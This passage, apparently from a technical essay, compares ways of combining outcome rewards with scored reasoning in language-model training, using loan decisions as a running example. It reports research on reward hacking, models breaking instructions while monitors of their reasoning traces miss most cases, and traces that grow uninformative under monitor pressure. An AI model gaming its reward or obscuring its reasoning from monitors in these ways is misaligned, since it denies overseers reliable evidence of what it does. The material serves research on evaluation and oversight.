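| Careful, loan defaults | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Careless, loan repaid | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Polished, wrong refusal | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.18 |

The weighted sum gives a polished but wrong answer almost as much reward as a careful note whose outcome was bad by chance. The gate gives neither any reward. Scoring the dimensions separately distinguishes the two, but only because one dimension measures factual accuracy and has most of the weight.

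All three formulas still give the careless note with the lucky outcome a higher score than the careful note with the default. Raising λ to 0.8 reverses this in the weighted sum, where the careful note gets 0.72 and the careless one 0.52. But it also raises the polished wrong answer to 0.64, so a developer who relies more on the reasoning score needs one that is harder to fool.

The gate's harshness matters little on this file because only 8% of such loans default. Careful approvals still average 0.87, and careless ones 0.64. Refusal is the right decision on the file with €2,400 of debt payments, but 70% of such applicants would repay, so a careful refusal matches the result only 30% of the time. With the same judge scores, the gate gives a careful refusal an average of 0.29 and a careless approval 0.49, while the weighted sum gives them 0.60 and 0.55. A lender can avoid the problem by basing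 O on the average profit over many simulated loans, so that approving this applicant always counts as wrong.

### Paying for reasoning only when the program works

Programming suits the approach of rewarding reasoning only when the answer is right, because tests can check the answer. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model one point for the correct format and one point if its program passed every test. The model could earn up to one more point for the reasoning it wrote before the program, but only if the program passed.

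The reasoning score came from a reward model trained to judge which of two versions of the same reasoning was better. The researchers had a larger model write these versions by improving or deliberately damaging the reasoning. Across several programming benchmarks, the average score was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training on test results alone and 58.5% after training with the gated reward. In a problem about perfect squares, the model trained on test results alone failed to consider negative numbers, while the model trained with the gated reward dealt with them at the start.

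When the researchers simply added the reasoning score to the other rewards, that score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 updates, while the quality of the programs stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict gate.

The reward model picked the better reasoning trace in 62.6% of 219 checked pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate seems to have made this weak scorer useful by restricting it to comparisons between programs that worked. The reasoning score also kept training going on easy problems, because it still ranks rollouts when they all pass and an outcome reward treats them alike.

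*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared the same three options on mathematics problems that a judge marked against a reference solution. Accuracy was 45.7% with the strict gate, 41.3% with a partial gate and 39.1% with a plain sum. With 46 test problems, however, those figures correspond to 21, 19 and 18 right answers, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The paper also reports that 34% of the wrong answers under the plain sum had reasoning scores of at least 3 out of 5, which is better evidence that a judge often rates the reasoning behind a wrong answer favourably.

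Training on a weighted sum of two rewards can work worse than training on either one alone. In Palandye and colleagues' experiment with a very small model, accuracy was 61% when the step reward had 90% of the weight and the outcome reward had 10%, 57% when the weights were equal, and 49% when the step reward had only 10%. The outcome reward alone gave 54%. They suspect that the two signals conflicted.

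### What the gate leaves unpaid

A gate provides no training signal when every attempt fails, which is common early in training. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes this problem for agents that operate websites. Rewarding each step independently produced agents that kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form. A strict gate stopped that but removed all guidance at the start. As a compromise, the paper recommends always rewarding structure and safety, rewarding progress only after checking the actual state of the site, and gating extras such as efficiency. In lending, a penalty for any figure that contradicts the file would likewise apply to every note, whatever the decision.

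Another remedy gives wrong answers partial credit. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) sets out an earlier scheme in which a strong model finds the first incorrect step. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns

1 / (1 + exp(βs + γ))

where s is the share of steps before the first mistake. With β at −4 and γ at 3, a wrong answer whose first mistake comes a quarter of the way through earns 0.12. A careful note without any mistake earns 0.73 even if the loan defaults. The scheme depends on the strong model noticing the mistake, since a polished wrong answer that deceives it would also earn 0.73.

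### When the outcome is a gain or a loss

Many decisions produce an amount of money instead of a right or wrong answer. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on stock picking, defines r as a portfolio's return over ten days minus the market's. A program retrieved the relevant passages from long news summaries. A judge then scored whether the passages supported the reasoning, whether the decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the decision fitted the passages. The average of these three scores is s.

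The simplest gate for such a case is r × s, which works for gains and fails for losses. Applied to a loan default that costs €6,000, it gives −5,400 for careful reasoning with s at 0.9 and −1,800 for careless reasoning with s at 0.3. The worse the reasoning, the smaller the penalty. In the experiment, a model trained this way had an average s of 0.71 on profitable picks and 0.58 on losing ones. Sun and colleagues therefore treated gains and losses differently:

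R = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive

R = r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

The default now gives −6,600 for the careful reasoning and −10,200 for the careless reasoning. With this version, s stayed at 0.97 on losing picks.

They compared it with a plain sum, r + 2s, and with the return alone. All training used Chinese stocks, and the tests covered the following four months.

| Reward | Return, China | Average s, China | Return, US |
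|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% |
| Sum | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% |
| Separate formulas for gains and losses | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% |

Training on returns alone severely damaged the reasoning, but profits still looked good, so a developer who tracked only profits would have missed the problem. The high values of s in the last two rows are weaker evidence, because s was part of the reward. None of the trained models earned more on US stocks than the untrained one, although US results varied by several points between runs.

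If the outcome is either 0 or 1, multiplying by it and gating on it are equivalent. For outcomes on a continuous scale, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that a cut-off did worse than multiplication. That paper combined quality with brevity, not with a score for reasoning, so its result applies to reasoning only by analogy.

### Separate dimensions

The multidimensional reward that Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From ‹Answer› to ‹Think›*, published in October 2025 needs no answer key. It has three parts:

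- **Confidence** is the probability that the model assigned to its own words.
- **Relevance** measures whether the reasoning fits the question, draws on any documents supplied and supports the answer.
- **Coherence** is a large reward model's rating of the reasoning as a piece of text.

The researchers put the three on a common scale within each group of rollouts and weighted them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, after trying out different weights on separate data. For combined training, they calculated one advantage from the outcome reward and another from the dimensions, and added them. These are results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

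| Benchmark | Outcome only | Dimensions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 40.8% | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 42.3% | 43.2% | 47.8% |
| Code (CodeScope) | 37.2% | 39.4% | 40.5% |
| Logical reasoning (MuSR) | 47.6% | 52.9% | 52.1% |

Across three models and eight benchmarks, the combination beat the outcome reward in 22 of 24 comparisons. It beat the dimensions alone in only 14 and tied with them in two.

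It is less clear that all three dimensions were necessary. When the researchers used the scores only to choose among the Llama model's answers, coherence alone picked a correct answer 78.55% of the time, and the weighted combination did so 78.57% of the time. However, they report that training on any single dimension helped on some tasks and hurt on others. For lending, the larger concern is that no dimension compares a stated figure with a verified one, so a note about an invented savings account could be confident, relevant and coherent.

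A reward can also combine a gate with separate dimensions. In *HaPRL*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them. A judge, which could consult a record of how a person had searched the same image, scored each search on five dimensions, such as whether the views contained enough evidence for the answer. The reward was the weighted total of these scores multiplied by O.

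That record raised accuracy more than the dimensions did. Average accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter model was 34.0% with the outcome reward, 36.4% with the five dimensions alone and 44.3% when the judge also had the human record. When the researchers gave the judge a record from the wrong question, accuracy fell to 28.6%. A loan officer's worked example for each training file might help a judge in the same way, though nobody has tested this for lending.

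The order of training also mattered. Chen, Niu and colleagues trained one model on 400 questions with their full reward, which scores searches, and another with the outcome reward, then trained both on 600 more questions with the outcome reward. The second stage added 6.1 percentage points for the model that started with the full reward and 0.9 for the other. If this holds elsewhere, a lender could use expensive human references early and cheaper scores later.

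Some attempts to add a process reward have failed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying judges, rules for matching intermediate values, and weighted mixtures on three model sizes. None gave a useful training signal, and any design that looked plausible for algebra differed from what logic problems required.

### Tests to keep out of training

Any score in the reward loses some of its value as evidence. Suppose that sound reasoning passes a certain test 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. A pass then changes the odds that a trace is sound:

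odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of sound traces / pass rate of flawed traces)

If sound traces pass the test 90% of the time and flawed ones pass 20% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 4.5. If half of all traces are sound, a trace that passes has an 82% chance of being sound. Now suppose the developer adds the test to the reward, and the model learns to produce flawed traces that pass 80% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.125, and a trace that passes has a 53% chance of being sound, barely above the 50% chance without the test. The overall pass rate rises from 55% to 85%, which looks like progress, but still only half of the traces are sound.

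Causal importance is a real example. *CRoS* (2026) found that rewarding it shortened traces to about 320 tokens, and only 30% of those traces explicitly derived the answer. More generally, Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines. Randomly dropping criteria from a rubric slows this, but every criterion still enters the reward eventually.

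A developer therefore needs some tests that never affect the reward. At a minimum, a different judge should do the final evaluation. In *BoT-GRPO* (2026), which trained a model to build web pages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied part of the reward and Claude Opus 4.6 evaluated the results. Two models from one company may miss the same errors, so a judge from another company, or a person, would be a stronger check. For counterfactual tests, a lender could train on some kinds of change to a file and audit with others, using a predictor that played no part in training.

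Even a held-out test becomes less reliable if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes. If each flawed version has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will pass.

### Whether to score the private trace

Developers usually keep the reasoning trace private and can have a *monitor*, a second model, read it for signs of misconduct. Some researchers want to keep the trace out of the reward altogether because they think a trace trained to look good is useless as evidence of what the model is doing. Even a reward on the published text can affect the trace, and *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) warns that direct or indirect pressure on the trace can make it less revealing.

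In February 2026, a group of researchers challenged the idea that this loss is inevitable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For each rollout they calculate

I = log p(output given its own trace) − log (average p(output) over all traces for the same case)

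Suppose the model writes four traces about a loan file and refuses the loan after one of them. The probability of refusal is 0.9 given that trace and 0.3 given each of the other three, so the average is 0.45 and I is log 2, or 0.69. If the probability were 0.9 after every trace, I would be 0, because a monitor would learn nothing new from reading the trace. The researchers divide I by the length of the output, cap it and add it to the task reward. In their experiments, adding a monitor's verdict to the reward made the traces less informative, but they stayed informative when the reward also included this term.

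In October, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a separate stage after ordinary training. This stage uses no labels or monitor verdicts, and it limits how far the output that follows a given trace can change. The researchers first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to write shorter traces, which made them less complete and harder to follow. On a set of science questions, the extra stage then recovered 56% of the lost quality and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered 24% of the lost quality. In a smaller model whose traces had become uninformative under pressure from a monitor, the share of cheating programs that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%.

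These results weaken the claim that any reward on the trace ruins it. However, they come largely from the same researchers, who also prove that an informative trace is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. The measure also does not test whether the trace is true.

Traces can mislead a monitor even when training doesn't reward them directly. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded only outcomes, using rewards that contradicted the models' instructions, for example by favoring answers over the stated word limit. The models broke their instructions 87% of the time on average, and a monitor reading the traces flagged only 18% of those cases. Detection improved by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, when the researchers had another model work out what the reward favored and added its description to the training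 prompts. A lender that rewards a model for agreeing with biased past decisions could get traces that discuss debts while the decisions depend on something else.

Choosing whether to score the trace or the justification is partly a tradeoff. Process reward models score the trace directly, and their gains in mathematics and programming depend on that. A lender that also wants to use the trace as evidence has good reason to score the justification instead, and to use the informativeness reward only in a separate stage. It should then test the result with a monitor that was not used in training.

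### An order of checks

Each check below is more useful once the earlier ones have passed. For example, there is little point in asking whether a reason drove a decision if the reason is false.

1. **Examine the outcome score before training.** This catches a reward that pays for luck or repeats the lender's past mistakes. As Yan and Hewitt's experiment suggests, a wrong target can also spoil the trace as a source of evidence.
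2. **Have a program compare every stated figure with the file.** This catches invented savings and misread debts. The penalty should apply whether or not the decision is right.
3. **Have a judge with the full file score the reasoning.** This catches conclusions that don't follow from the facts, and omissions if the criteria name what must be present. If the right decision is known, the gate is the best-supported way to include the score. If results depend on luck, the developer should average them or use a sum in which factual accuracy has its own large weight.
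4. **Compare early and late outputs with a stronger judge.** This catches reward hacking while there is still time to stop. The stronger judge's scores should stay out of the reward.
5. **Change the file and run the model again.** This catches reasons that are true but had no influence, such as debts cited in a decision that religion determined. At least some of the changes should be new to the model.
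6. **Change the facts that the explanation cites and apply the rules again.** This catches explanations that would leave the applicant refused even after acting on them. It requires rules that a program can run.
7. **Give loan officers a random sample, with the files but without the results.** This catches faults that nobody wrote a criterion for, and withholding the results protects the ratings from outcome bias.
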